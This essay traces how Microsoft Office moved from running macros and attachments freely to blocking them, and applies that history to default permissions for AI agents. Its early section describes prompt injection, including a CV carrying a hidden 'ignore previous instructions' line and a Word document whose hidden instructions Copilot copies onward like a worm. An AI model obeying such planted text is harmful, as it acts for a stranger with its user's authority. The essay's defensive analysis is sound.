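# What the lockdown of Office macros and email attachments teaches about default permissions for AI agents

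## Macros, attachments, agents and default settings

Microsoft Office is a family of programs that includes Word, Excel and the mail program Outlook. Since the mid-1990s, strangers have been able to send its users documents and email attachments that run code when someone opens them. At first Office let that code run freely. Later it showed warnings, and by 2024 it blocked macros from the internet and the riskier attachments unless someone took deliberate steps to allow them. In 2025 and 2026 the makers of AI agents, which are language models that can act on a person's computer and accounts, had to make a similar decision about what their software may do by default, meaning when neither the user nor an administrator has chosen a setting.

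### Macros and attachments

A macro is a small program, stored inside a document, that the Office application can run. Most macros do routine, useful work. Microsoft's *Quick start*, a help page for Excel, gives the example of someone who prepares a monthly report for the accounting manager and has to put the names of customers with overdue accounts in red and bold. That person can record the formatting once with the macro recorder and then repeat it with a shortcut key. The recorder saves the steps as code in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the language of most Office macros since 1997. According to Microsoft's *Automate tasks with the Macro Recorder*, those steps can include importing data from outside, so a macro can also fetch the month's figures.

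According to Microsoft's reference guide, VBA code can automate nearly anything a person can do in Office with a mouse, a keyboard or a dialog box, and can repeat it a hundred times as easily as once. This applies to email as well as documents. The code runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, who may not be the person who wrote the code.

An attachment is a file sent with an email. Some attachments are programs, such as .exe files, and opening one runs it. Others are documents, which most people think of as things to read, but a document that contains a macro is also a program. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a book on malicious code, describes how antivirus researchers who had only needed to search programs and the start-up area of a disk suddenly had to search everything. Recipients, who had fewer tools, could no longer tell from a file's type whether opening it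 would run something.

A program that can send email can also email copies of itself. In the history of email, "worm" usually means a malicious program that sends copies of itself to other computers. Strict definitions are narrower. IEEE's *Worm*, for instance, reserves the word for programs that spread without a host file or any action by the user, which would exclude a program that waits for each recipient to open an attachment. The looser sense is more useful here because a default can influence the user's decision to open the file.

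### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse, send messages or run commands for a user. What it can do depends on its permissions, which vary widely. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent on test versions of Windows can get read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) covers agents that answer email, work on websites where the user is already logged in, and complete purchases. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and changes files on a developer's machine. An agent with all of these permissions would have about as much access as a person using the user's computer while logged in to the user's accounts.

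Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user. Prompt injection is text placed in that material to make the agent follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given an order to a system they have no right to use.

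David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of a word. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or mark which text comes from outside, and David C expects such measures to make attacks harder but never impossible. David C proposes calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without those privileges can steer.

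The description also fits Word with a macro in it fairly well. Whoever writes a malicious macro cannot directly open the recipient's files or send mail from the recipient's account, but can do both through the recipient's copy of Office. Similarly, an attacker who injects an instruction cannot log in to the recipient's shopping account or mailbox, but may reach them through an agent that is already logged in. In both cases, material from a stranger can cause actions carried out with the user's authority.

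OpenAI compares the need to understand prompt injection with the need to understand computer viruses in the early 2000s, and Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* makes the comparison its whole argument. Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) reports Håkon Måløy's finding that hidden instructions in a Word document can lead Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to copy them into the next document it helps to write, so that they spread as a worm without needing a macro. The two threats are much less alike in the actual harm recorded. Macro viruses were infecting computers all over the world by 1995, whereas OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that attackers had not yet taken up prompt injection to any significant extent.

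### How many people keep a default

Most people leave most settings alone. The best-known evidence concerns Word. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, recalls an experiment from the early days of personal computing, in which usability researchers asked people to email them the file where Word kept its settings. Several hundred people did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, so nearly everyone was working without it. The users the researchers interviewed assumed Microsoft had turned it off for a reason.

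Spool's contacts in the Office group found that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, expecting someone to supply the real values later. Nobody did, so the settings stayed at zero, which meant off.

This is closer to an anecdote than a study, since Spool gives no date or sampling method. People willing to find a settings file and mail it to a stranger were probably more comfortable with computers than the average user, which would raise the share of changed settings. The interviews may be more informative than the percentage, because they showed that participants took the default as expert advice. Someone who reasons that way will take a default that runs macros as Microsoft's judgement that macros are safe.

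*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more careful measurement. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and offered one randomly assigned group $10 to change their default search engine for two days. Of the Google users in that group, 81% took the money and moved to Bing. After the two days the researchers gave no further instructions or payment, so anyone who preferred Google could switch back. Bing's share among the people who had switched was still 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

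Everyone in that group had changed this setting with guidance a few days earlier, so not knowing how can hardly explain much of the result. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching has almost no effect on users' choices and that about a third of users are persistently inattentive. They asked another group to choose a search engine, and only 1.2% of the Google users in it chose Bing. Changing the default moved far more people than asking them to choose.

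Neither study tested a security setting, and in the search experiment the default's effect partly wore off. Within two months, more than half of the switchers' searching was no longer on Bing. There is some reason to expect a security default to last longer, because a person who misses Google gets a reminder with every search, while a person whose copy of Word would run a stranger's macro gets none until the macro runs.

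Programmers are the clearest exception. Spool found that programmers and designers often changed more than 40% of the options. Claude Code's users, who are largely developers, show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, when the default was to ask for approval. People have a reason to change a default that keeps interrupting them.

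Large organisations depend less on the default, because their IT staff can use an administrator policy to impose a setting on all users. Smaller ones may not have that choice. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* recommends such a policy for macros, but it is available only in the enterprise edition of Microsoft 365 Apps. Most firms on the business edition, and most people at home, will run whatever default Microsoft ships.

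A permissive default is also easy to change in its first year, but gets harder to change as more legitimate work comes to rely on it. Second Thoughts recounts that in Windows 95, any program could do anything to any data on the machine, and developers built their software on that assumption. By the time the danger was clear, removing that access would have broken thousands of programs that millions of people used.

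### The possible defaults, in order

A software maker has roughly six choices between letting everything run and letting nothing run, listed here from most permissive to strictest.

1. Run silently. The action happens and the user sees nothing beforehand. Office still treats macros this way if the file sits in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted from the checks.
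2. Warn. The product holds the action back, shows a notice and lets the user go ahead with one click. Until Microsoft changed the default in 2022, a document with macros from the internet opened under a security warning with an "Enable Content" button.
3. Ask each time. The user gets a permission prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files.
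4. Let an automated check decide. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier (here, a second model that judges each proposed action) lets the action through or blocks it. The user sees no prompt for most actions.
5. Block with an override. The action fails, but the user or an administrator can take separate steps to allow it. In current versions of Office the banner on a document from the internet has no button to enable macros. The user has to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".
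6. Block without an override. The action fails and the product offers no way to allow it. Gmail refuses .exe files as attachments, even inside a .zip archive, as Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* explains.

Warnings and permission prompts can look alike on the screen, but they differ in how much one answer covers. A click on "Enable Content" applied to the whole file, and Office treated the file as trusted from then on. A permission prompt covers one action, so the user has many more chances both to catch a bad action and to click without reading.

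The automated check has the least fixed place in the order because its effect depends on how strict the classifier is. A classifier that passes nearly everything amounts to running silently, while a strict one is close to a block. Automated checks are not unique to agents. Gmail also refuses documents with malicious macros, so Google's systems must be sorting bad macros from good ones without asking the user.

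Users can get around almost all of these blocks. Google suggests that senders who are sure a blocked file is safe upload it to Google Drive and attach it from there. Outlook also blocks .exe attachments, but Microsoft tells users on its help page that they can rename file.exe to file.docx, send it, and have the recipient change the name back. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but a user who wants to do that can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The stricter defaults remove the one-click override, so a stranger who once needed only a click from the victim now has to talk that person through renaming a file or finding a box in a properties window.

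A feature that ships switched off belongs with the blocks that have an override. The Windows agent features, for example, are off by default, and only an administrator of the machine can turn them on. Once they are on, newer preview versions of Windows ask by default for consent when an agent requests files in the six folders, and the user can change that to "Allow always" or "Never allow". Office also has more than one default. It runs a macro silently from a Trusted Location but blocks the same macro when it arrives by email, because Windows labels files that come from the internet. A single product can therefore have several defaults, depending on the kind of action and the source of the material.

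## 1995–2000: macro viruses, email worms and warnings that failed

### Concept

In 1995 Word ran macros by default. A macro with one of a few special names, such as AutoOpen or AutoClose, ran automatically when the named event occurred, no matter who had written the document. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, reported that this feature was on by default and difficult to turn off. Word's help gave a startup command to disable it, but the command did not work. Wells, in the July 1996 analysis *Concept*, describes trying the command and still catching the virus.

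A virus is a program that copies itself into other files, and a macro virus uses macros to do this. The macro virus Concept, which antivirus researchers first described in August 1995, spread in two stages.

1. Someone opened an infected document, and its AutoOpen macro ran. The macro checked whether this copy of Word already had the virus. If not, it copied the virus into Normal.dot, the global template that Word loads for every document.
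2. One of the copied macros had the name FileSaveAs, so Word ran it in place of its own Save As command. From then on, each document the user saved for the first time or under a new name received a copy of the virus, including the AutoOpen macro. When a colleague opened that document, the first stage began again on the colleague's computer.

Concept did little besides spread. When it first infected a computer, it displayed a box with the digit 1, and its PayLoad macro contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point." The virus worked on both Windows and Macintosh because it needed only Word. Word let any macro run when a document was opened, write to the global template and replace a menu command, so Concept spread without exploiting a bug.

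Microsoft helped to spread the Concept virus. In August 1995 it sent hundreds of computer makers a CD-ROM for testing Windows 95, and *MS-Word Macro Viruses* attributes much of Concept's reach to an infected document on that disc. A few weeks later, Digital Equipment Corporation made the same mistake with a disk for delegates at a conference in Dublin. Microsoft never confirmed an industry rumour, repeated in The Independent's *Following the wrong script*, that one of its contractors wrote the virus.

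Microsoft's public response was fairly candid. Michael Hebert, a group product manager, said Word was the first example of something that could happen to many applications. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* quotes him as saying, "So it is, in a sense, a wake-up call." The company also said that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called for help were reporting the virus. That figure is a poor measure of how far Concept had spread, because the virus did so little that most people had no reason to call.

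Counts of virus incidents give a better idea of Concept's spread. Virus Bulletin (1995), a trade magazine, had 12 reports of Concept among 282 virus reports for September 1995, or 4.3%. The share was 14.2% in its July 1996 survey, as quoted in Safetynet's *VNmacro v1.01d* (1996). By then Concept had led the magazine's table for months. These figures include only incidents that people noticed and reported, so they show Concept overtaking other viruses but not how many computers had it. Wells heard from researchers who found it "everywhere" in large companies, and regretted that nobody had studied what it cost them.

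Antivirus products were slow to catch up. Of 24 that Virus Bulletin tested in mid-1996, eight still missed Concept at their default settings. Microsoft had released a free tool, but it recognised only Concept, which Microsoft called "prank macros" in the tool's instructions. By February 1996 CIAC was listing six macro viruses, one of them for Excel. One of the new viruses tried to format the hard drive, and another erased documents as the user opened them. A second version of Microsoft's tool alerted users whenever a document contained any macro, but people still had to hear about the tool and install it.

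### Office 97 asks the user

Office 97 built that check into the product. When a user opened a Word, Excel or PowerPoint document that contained macros, a dialog offered to open it with macros enabled or disabled, or not to open it. Microsoft's *WD*, a support article on Word, confirms that the protection was on by default. This was the first change to the default since Concept, from running macros silently to warning the user first.

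According to Microsoft's *WD97*, the dialog told users to enable the macros if they were sure the document came from a trusted source and to disable them otherwise, but it gave them almost no information to help them decide. *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, a report for the US National Security Agency (Christman, Kolencik and colleagues, 2002), describes the dialog's faults. Office 97 could not identify who had written a macro, so a user's own macro set off the same warning as a stranger's. Users who disabled the macros could not then read the code in Office to check whether it was harmless. Administrators could not enforce the warning, and users could turn off all future warnings with a checkbox in the dialog. How to turn them back on was much less obvious.

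It also raised false alarms, because any customisation of a document triggered the warning, even a harmless one. According to another Microsoft article, also titled *WD97*, the warning could appear even after a user had deleted every macro from a file, because the check reacted to empty storage that Word left behind.

In other cases the warning dialog did not appear when it should have. FitzGerald (1999), in a message to a security mailing list, answered someone who had found that Word 97 gave no warning when printing documents directly from Windows Explorer. FitzGerald called this very old news and said there were several other such gaps.

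Even a perfectly reliable dialog would have left users with a bad choice. Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* acknowledges that a document which depends on macros is effectively broken if an unsure user disables them. Disabling macros therefore caused immediate trouble whenever they were legitimate, as they usually were, while enabling them did harm only in the rare case of a virus. CERT (2001), a centre that publishes security advisories, quotes a Microsoft bulletin saying that the Excel and PowerPoint 97 framework made it difficult for a user to make an informed decision. Microsoft's later *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* says that most users had dismissed such warnings to get their work done.

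### Melissa

Concept spread only when someone shared an infected document. Melissa, a Word macro virus that appeared in March 1999, arrived in a document attached to an email. Once the recipient opened the document and the macro ran, it automatically mailed itself to addresses in the recipient's Outlook address book, which made it a worm as well.

Macros that spread by email were easy to write. Christman and colleagues print a harmless example in about two dozen lines. It finds the name of the document it is in, starts Outlook, opens the address book, creates a message, attaches the document, adds every address as a recipient and sends it. The macro could do this because one Office application could freely control another, a feature that companies used for legitimate automation.

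The worm's messages came from people the recipients knew. In *Microsoft Office 97 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, an earlier report for the National Security Agency, Breon and Katano (1999) wrote that this made recipients likely to open the document. They also warned that digitally signing email would not help much, since the macro could send mail with the victim's signature.

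Breon and Katano insist that Word's macro check could easily have prevented the outbreak, because every victim had either enabled the macros or turned the check off earlier. They seem to have deduced this from how Word worked, since they cite no survey of victims. The gaps FitzGerald lists make "every" doubtful, but the deduction is reasonable for someone who simply opened the attachment in Word 97. Word had been warning about macros by default for about two years by then, and this had not stopped what was then the fastest-spreading macro virus to date.

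A warning can protect most of the people who see it and still fail to stop a worm. KC Lemson, who tested attachments for the Outlook team, recalls in Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1* that Melissa mailed itself to about the first 50 entries in the address book. If one recipient in five opens the document and enables the macro, each infected computer infects ten more. A warning that halves that rate still leaves five new infections for each old one, and the worm takes only a little longer to reach everybody. To make the outbreak shrink, the warning would have to keep the rate below one recipient in 50. This calculation ignores recipients who already have the worm, so it applies best to the early stage.

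As a crude stopgap, according to Lemson, administrators commonly put 50 dummy names beginning with AAAAA at the top of the company address list, so that Melissa would send its messages to them instead of to real people. Microsoft's own list still had them years later.

### Office 2000: signed macros and security levels

Microsoft had already designed a better safeguard than the Office 97 dialog when Melissa appeared. A white paper on macro security in Office 2000, which Microsoft (1999) published that same month, described two new features. The first was signed macros. A developer obtains a certificate from an authority that checks the developer's identity, then uses it to digitally sign the macro code. Office can then show who signed the code and detect whether anyone has changed it since. The second was a choice of three security levels, which determined how Office treated signed and unsigned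 macros.

| Level | Unsigned macro | Signed macro, source not yet trusted | Signed macro, trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Office disables it without a message | User can disable it, or trust that source from then on | Runs |
| Medium | User chooses for each file | User sees who signed it and chooses | Runs |
| Low | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Medium was close to the Office 97 dialog, but Microsoft had removed the checkbox that turned off future warnings. High blocked unsigned macros unless the user lowered the level in the menus or signed the macro. Microsoft's stated reason for High was that users carelessly clicked Enable Macros.

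Word 2000 came set to High because more viruses spread in Word documents, according to the white paper. Excel 2000 came set to Medium, according to Microsoft's *XL2000*, a support article about Excel macros that had stopped working. The white paper mentions High as a default only for Word, which suggests that PowerPoint was also set to Medium. Access, Outlook and FrontPage had no such levels for VBA macros.

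Christman and colleagues, writing in 2002, disagree and give High as the default for Word, Excel and PowerPoint alike. Microsoft's Outlook update of June 2000 probably explains at least part of the difference. According to the support article, installing it raised Excel's level to High, so High would have looked like Excel's default in a fully updated copy of Office. Microsoft's own documents are better evidence for Office as it shipped in 1999.

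Blocking also stopped macros that users wanted to run. Microsoft warned in the white paper that some users' old macros would no longer run in Word 2000, probably because nobody had signed them. When the Outlook update later set Excel's macro security to High, a macro that was supposed to run at a certain event did not run, and the user saw no message. Microsoft told users with this problem to change the level to Medium or Low.

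The hope in the white paper was that all legitimate macros would eventually be signed, so that users would see a warning only when something was wrong. But a commercial certificate cost money, required an identity check and expired after a year. Office included a tool for making a free certificate, but other people's computers would warn against trusting it. A software company could manage this, but an office worker who had recorded a macro in a document for three colleagues had much less reason to bother, since those colleagues could lower their security level instead.

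Excel's older macros, written in a language called XLM, could not be signed, and Excel could not fully disable them. At the High setting, Excel therefore would not open workbooks that contained them, although some companies and some of the add-ins Microsoft shipped with Excel still relied on XLM. This may have been a reason not to make High the default in Excel, though the white paper does not give it as one.

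A signature shows who signed the code, but a developer with an infected computer can sign a virus by accident. Under the High setting, the Enable Macros button stayed grey until the user ticked a box to always trust the macro's source. Christman and colleagues point out that users therefore couldn't trust a source just once. Someone who needed one macro from a supplier had to let all of that supplier's future macros run without a warning. By default, Office also trusted the templates and add-ins already installed on the computer, so that users' own tools would keep working.

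Microsoft undercut the new security levels in its white paper by telling users who updated their virus scanner regularly that they might feel safe enough to run at Low and avoid all the warnings, though it admitted that scanners would miss new viruses. Christman and colleagues rejected this advice and recommended Medium or High for everyone. A worm like Melissa spread most while it was new, when a scanner was least likely to recognise it.

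Word 2000 was nevertheless a large step because it replaced a warning with a block that users could override. It protected only people who had upgraded, and only against macros. The next two outbreaks reached Outlook users through email attachments, which Word's macro security levels did not cover.

### ExploreZip and the first Outlook patch

ExploreZip appeared a few months after Melissa. It replied to messages in the victim's inbox and attached itself to the replies, so each recipient got what looked like an answer to an email they had sent.

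Users heard repeatedly that they should not open attachments from strangers. Lemson, who called ExploreZip "pretty brilliant", noted that this rule was useless against it. Melissa had already weakened the rule by sending mail from acquaintances, but a careful person might have wondered why an acquaintance was suddenly sending a document. ExploreZip raised less suspicion because it arrived as a reply to the recipient's own message. In both cases the sender's identity was real, but the recipient could not tell from it whether the sender had meant to send the file.

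After these two outbreaks, the Outlook team wanted a dialog that would make people think twice, because it believed many users did not realise how dangerous attachments could be. Microsoft released a patch with this warning in June 1999 and revised it in July. The warning appeared when a user tried to open certain types of attachment, such as an .exe program. Microsoft's *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update* gives the text, which said that the file might contain a virus and that it was important to be very certain the file was safe. The user could not open the file from the message, but could click a button to save it to disk and then open it there.

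Saving an attachment to disk before opening it did not make the file any safer. Microsoft said in its article that the patch did not detect or remove viruses, and that a file infected in the message was still infected on the disk. Saving it was "simply an extra chance to consider the safety of the attached file." The patch slowed users down, on the theory that they opened dangerous attachments because they did not stop to think. A few more seconds would not help people who believed the message was genuine, and ExploreZip's replies were very convincing.

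The patch was prompted partly by Melissa, which spread in a Word document, but it did not apply to Word, Excel or PowerPoint files. These opened from a message as before, and Microsoft referred users to the macro settings in each application. Anyone still on Office 97 had only the earlier dialog to protect them.

As with the macro tool of 1995, users had to download and install this. They could turn it off by adding a value to the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

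### ILOVEYOU

In May 2000 a worm called ILOVEYOU reached computers around the world. It was a script, a small program in an attached file ending in .vbs, and it did not need Word to run. When a recipient opened the attachment, Windows ran the script, which mailed copies of itself to the people in the recipient's Outlook address book.

It spread inside Microsoft too. Lemson saved every copy that arrived from a colleague to find out, in the post's words, "what idiots opened the attachment". Each message had a field recording which version of Outlook had sent it, and many came from the version with the 1999 patch. Lemson and the team concluded that the warning had not worked.

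This observation is striking because the person who made it had tested the patch and checked the version numbers. The employees also worked for a software company and should have been better prepared than most. If the warning appeared on their screens, they ignored it, saved the file and opened it from the disk, and the worm continued to spread.

Whether the warning appeared is less certain, because Microsoft's article contradicts itself. It lists .vbs among the file types that triggered the warning, but a few paragraphs later it states that .vbs files were not affected. The article covers both the June release and the July revision, so perhaps each statement was true of one of them. Some of Lemson's colleagues may have had a patched Outlook that opened ILOVEYOU without any warning. Lemson presumably knew which files the patch covered and still treated the outbreak as a test that the patch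 had failed. That makes it more likely that the warning covered scripts, but Lemson's post does not confirm it.

The anecdote also can't show how much the warning helped, because Lemson saw messages only from people who had opened the attachment. Colleagues who read the warning and deleted the file sent nothing. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 900 of them with the patch, and the warning cuts the share who open the attachment from 20% to 10%. Then 90 people with the patch and 20 without it pass the worm on. More than four in five of the senders have the patch, even though its warning halved their chance of opening the attachment. Many of Microsoft's staff probably did have the patch, but Lemson gives no figures for either group. The post, from about 2004, also relies on memory.

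If the warning covered scripts, the anecdote does support a narrower conclusion, that enough people clicked past the warning to keep the worm spreading. Because the worm mailed itself to a whole address book, it hardly matters whether the 1999 patch had no effect or halved the number of people who opened the file.

The cost of these outbreaks is much harder to establish than how they spread. Breon and Katano report that Melissa disrupted some mail servers, but they do not say whose, for how long or at what expense. In an interview about the next Outlook update, Microsoft (2000) described ILOVEYOU as infecting computers worldwide and spoke of damaging attacks, but gave no number of machines or sum of money. Most of the loss from a worm like this is working time spent cleaning computers or waiting for email to return. Few organisations record that time, so any worldwide total depends heavily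 on guesses about how many computers were infected and how many hours of work were lost for each one.

In the same interview, Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president in charge of Office, said that ILOVEYOU would not have spread if people had not opened the attachment. That is true, but Melissa had also relied on people opening an attachment, and Microsoft had had a year since then to learn that they would. When asked why Outlook had not included the new protections from the start, he said that software makers could not know what virus writers would attack next.

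For macros, at least, the danger had been clear for years. In *What a (Winword.)Concept*, an early analysis of the 1995 Concept virus, Gordon wrote that researchers had known someone would eventually exploit a macro language this way. Hebert called the virus a wake-up call the same year. The particular worm was unpredictable, but by 2000 a stranger's code running with the user's permissions was not a new problem.

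Sinofsky also listed what Microsoft had done before ILOVEYOU: the option to disable macros in Office 97, signatures and the automatic disabling of unsigned macros in Office 2000, and the 1999 attachment warning. Except for the block on unsigned macros, these measures left the final decision to the recipient. In June 2000 Microsoft released an Outlook update that took that decision away for the most dangerous types of attachment.

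## 2000–2002: Outlook stops users opening dangerous attachments

Microsoft announced the Outlook E-mail Security Update on 15 May 2000, less than two weeks after ILOVEYOU began to spread. It was a free download for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000. Microsoft (2000) called it an "unprecedented step" because it took popular functions away from people who already had Outlook.

In a post for Microsoft about this period, Lemson names three problems that the Outlook team set out to solve: users could open and run dangerous files, a virus could quickly gather addresses from Outlook, and it could then use Outlook to mail itself out. The team blocked certain attachments and added the Object Model Guard, a set of prompts that appeared when a program tried to read addresses or send mail. The update also restricted scripts in the body of a message, which needed no attachment.

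### Level 1 and Level 2 attachments

The update sorted attachments by file extension. Level 1, the "unsafe" group, had 38 extensions at the June release, according to Microsoft's support article *OL98*. They included .exe programs and the .vbs scripts that had carried ILOVEYOU, as well as help files, screen savers and internet shortcuts. Outlook left Level 1 files in the message, but users could not open, save, print or delete them. If a user forwarded the message, the copy went out without the file. In a list of known problems, Microsoft suggested that users recover disk space by forwarding the message to themselves and then deleting the original.

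The block covered old mail too, so Microsoft advised people to save any Level 1 files they needed before they installed the update.

Users could still open a Level 2 file, but they had to save it to disk first, as with the 1999 warning. Bekker (2000) reports in *Microsoft Releases "Love Bug" Fix* that .zip archives were the only Level 2 type in the May test version. By June, Level 2 was empty unless an administrator added file types to it, and a .zip file opened like any ordinary attachment. Christopher DeMarco, a network administrator, complained in Redmond Channel Partner's *Air Force Paper Details Vulnerabilities in Patched Outlook* that users could not recover a file Outlook had suppressed but could open anything that came in a .zip archive, "even if it is a virus".

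Outlook let through every file type that was not on the list. If someone installed a program with a new file extension, Outlook treated its files as ordinary attachments until an administrator added the extension to the list. Lemson recalls that choosing the types was tricky because the team wanted to catch every executable type on a typical computer, but Microsoft did not want another company to sue it for blocking that company's files, even dangerous ones.

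The update did not block Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, although Melissa had spread in a Word document. Microsoft's *Description of known interoperability issues with the Outlook E-mail Security update* explains that these programs had their own macro security, which the update switched on. Access had none, so Outlook blocked Access databases outright. The update set macro security to High, but this gave less protection in older versions of Office. According to Microsoft's *OL2000*, an article for developers, Office 97 still asked users whether to run macros, so someone who had installed the update could still run a macro virus with one click.

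### The Object Model Guard

Melissa and ILOVEYOU both used Outlook's object model, the set of commands through which other programs can control it. With the update installed, Outlook asked the user before carrying out the riskier commands.

When a program tried to read the address book, the user could refuse, allow it once, or allow it for up to ten minutes, long enough for a handheld computer to synchronise. The guard also covered addresses in contacts, in meeting requests and in the sender and recipient lines of messages. It also appeared when a program tried to save a message as a file, because the program could then have searched the file for addresses.

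Outlook was stricter about sending and asked the user to approve each message separately. "No" was the default answer, and the Yes button did not work for the first five seconds. Lemson explains that a worm could otherwise send hundreds or thousands of copies before a user who noticed it could react. The wait would also slow down a program that pressed Yes by itself. In the interview with Microsoft, Sinofsky spoke of people unknowingly sending an infected email to 500 friends. Sending those messages one at a time under the new rule would have taken 500 clicks and more than 40 minutes.

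That arithmetic only works if the worm sends separate messages, because the wait applied once per message, however many recipients it had. The sample macro that Christman and colleagues printed addresses a single message to the whole address book, so it would presumably have needed one approval to read the addresses and one to send.

The attachment rules stopped programs from sending Level 1 files through Outlook, whatever the user answered. ILOVEYOU therefore could not have mailed out its script through Outlook from an updated computer, which protected the owner's contacts, even those who had not installed the update. A program could still send a Word document if the user agreed.

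The guard made no exception for signed code, so a digitally signed program that sent mail through Outlook triggered the same prompts as a worm.

### Scripts inside messages

A message in HTML, the format of web pages, can contain a script. The security zones of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, determined whether Outlook ran it. The update moved mail from the Internet zone, where it had the same rules as most websites, to the stricter Restricted Sites zone.

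The move to the Restricted Sites zone would not have stopped every script on its own. *Outlook Tips and Techniques* (Mosher, 2000) points out that the zone's default settings still allowed scripts classed as harmless, such as one that made an alert pop up. Users might mistake the alert for a virus, and calming them down could take a help desk as much time as dealing with a real virus. By the June release, Microsoft had also turned off scripting within the zone. *Outlook Security Update Now Available* (Slepner) lists this change among the additions since May.

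In May Microsoft had said that users who preferred less security could easily change the zone back. In Outlook 2000, doing so had little effect on scripts, because the updated program disabled scripts in messages whatever the zone settings were.

### The backlash and the administrator controls

Microsoft put out a test version of the update before the full release, which it planned for the week of 22 May. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft to delay security patch* (2000), users of the test version could add file types to the blocked list but could not remove any. Administrators seem to have had no more control than users.

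John Pescatore, research director for network security at the consultancy Gartner, said that Microsoft had "rushed to market" with the update to answer criticism and had got it badly wrong. IT managers objected most to being unable to remove the update on its own, since removing it from Outlook 2000 meant uninstalling all of Office and starting over. In Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook* (2000), Alex Polomski, who managed network systems at the Massachusetts Department of Education, said that pushing such an update out to users "would be a nightmare".

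Pescatore and a Gartner colleague, Chris LeTocq, also wrote that Microsoft had made Outlook more secure but less useful as a platform for other software. ESJ's *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* (2000) quotes their note and adds that after Melissa, Microsoft had given people tools and let them decide, but was now imposing a decision on them. Lemson writes that "pretty much everyone hated" the update. Outside experts on Outlook called it the "HELL patch" and made badges that showed it in flames.

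That is an exaggeration, since some security specialists were pleased. Richard M. Smith, an independent consultant, said in InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves* that it was the first time in two years that Microsoft had admitted it needed to do something. Microsoft may also have had legal reasons. *New Outlook Patch Prevents Spread of E-Mail-Based Viruses* (2000), a report by the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft, lists potential liability for failing to act among the company's motives for the update.

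Microsoft had expected such complaints. Lisa Gurry, a product manager for Office, told Computerworld that the company had hesitated to build protection into Outlook, even after Melissa, because it feared the program would lose much of its appeal and usefulness. That fear explains the earlier defaults better than Sinofsky's remark that nobody could know what virus writers would attack next.

Within about a week of the announcement, Microsoft made one concession, promising controls for administrators. It postponed the release to build them. Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlook patch delayed again* (2000) attributes a second delay to further compatibility testing. The update came out on 7 June, about two weeks late.

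Microsoft's *Administrator information about the Outlook E-mail Security update* sets out how the controls worked.

1. The administrator created a public folder with a fixed name on the company's Exchange server, Microsoft's mail server for organisations, and gave ordinary users permission only to read it.
2. Using a special form in that folder, the administrator chose which file types were Level 1 or Level 2 and when the prompts appeared. Groups or individuals could have exceptions.
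3. The administrator set a value in the Windows registry on each user's computer. When Outlook started, it looked for this value and, if it was there, fetched the user's settings from the folder.

If the value was missing, Outlook applied every restriction. A company that did nothing, or made a mistake in the set-up, therefore got the strict default.

People without an Exchange mailbox got no control over the update's settings. Sinofsky confirmed that end users could not customise it and said that limiting the controls to organisations with security on their servers was the only way to ensure an appropriate level of protection. The reasoning was that these organisations would scan mail for viruses before it reached anyone. But the set-up steps include no check that the server scanned mail. The controls depended on the user's mail going to an Exchange mailbox, so a company could unblock .exe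 files without scanning its mail. A home user without such a mailbox could not unblock them, however careful they were.

Pescatore was right about the controls. Lemson, who worked on the team, agreed and could not see how anyone had thought Microsoft would get away without them. The critics won no change on removing the update. ESJ's *Microsoft Re-releases Outlook Patch* (2000) lists the missing uninstaller among the problems that had worried users and remained in the final version. Outlook 98 users, however, could remove the update through the Windows control panel.

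### What stopped working

The effect was most visible in mail merge, which sends a personalised copy of a letter to each person on a list. Each copy was a separate message, so the user had to approve each one after a five-second wait. In an example from Microsoft's list of known problems, a merge to 100 people took over eight minutes of clicking Yes every five seconds. Slipstick Systems, a firm that specialised in Outlook, said this made the feature essentially unusable.

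Owners of Palm and Windows CE handhelds had to approve access each time they synchronised their contacts. Some found that synchronisation failed even after they approved it, and Microsoft advised them in a second article, *OL2000*, to ask the manufacturer for a new version. Synchronising remotely over a network was no longer possible, according to InternetNews, presumably because nobody was at the computer to answer the prompt.

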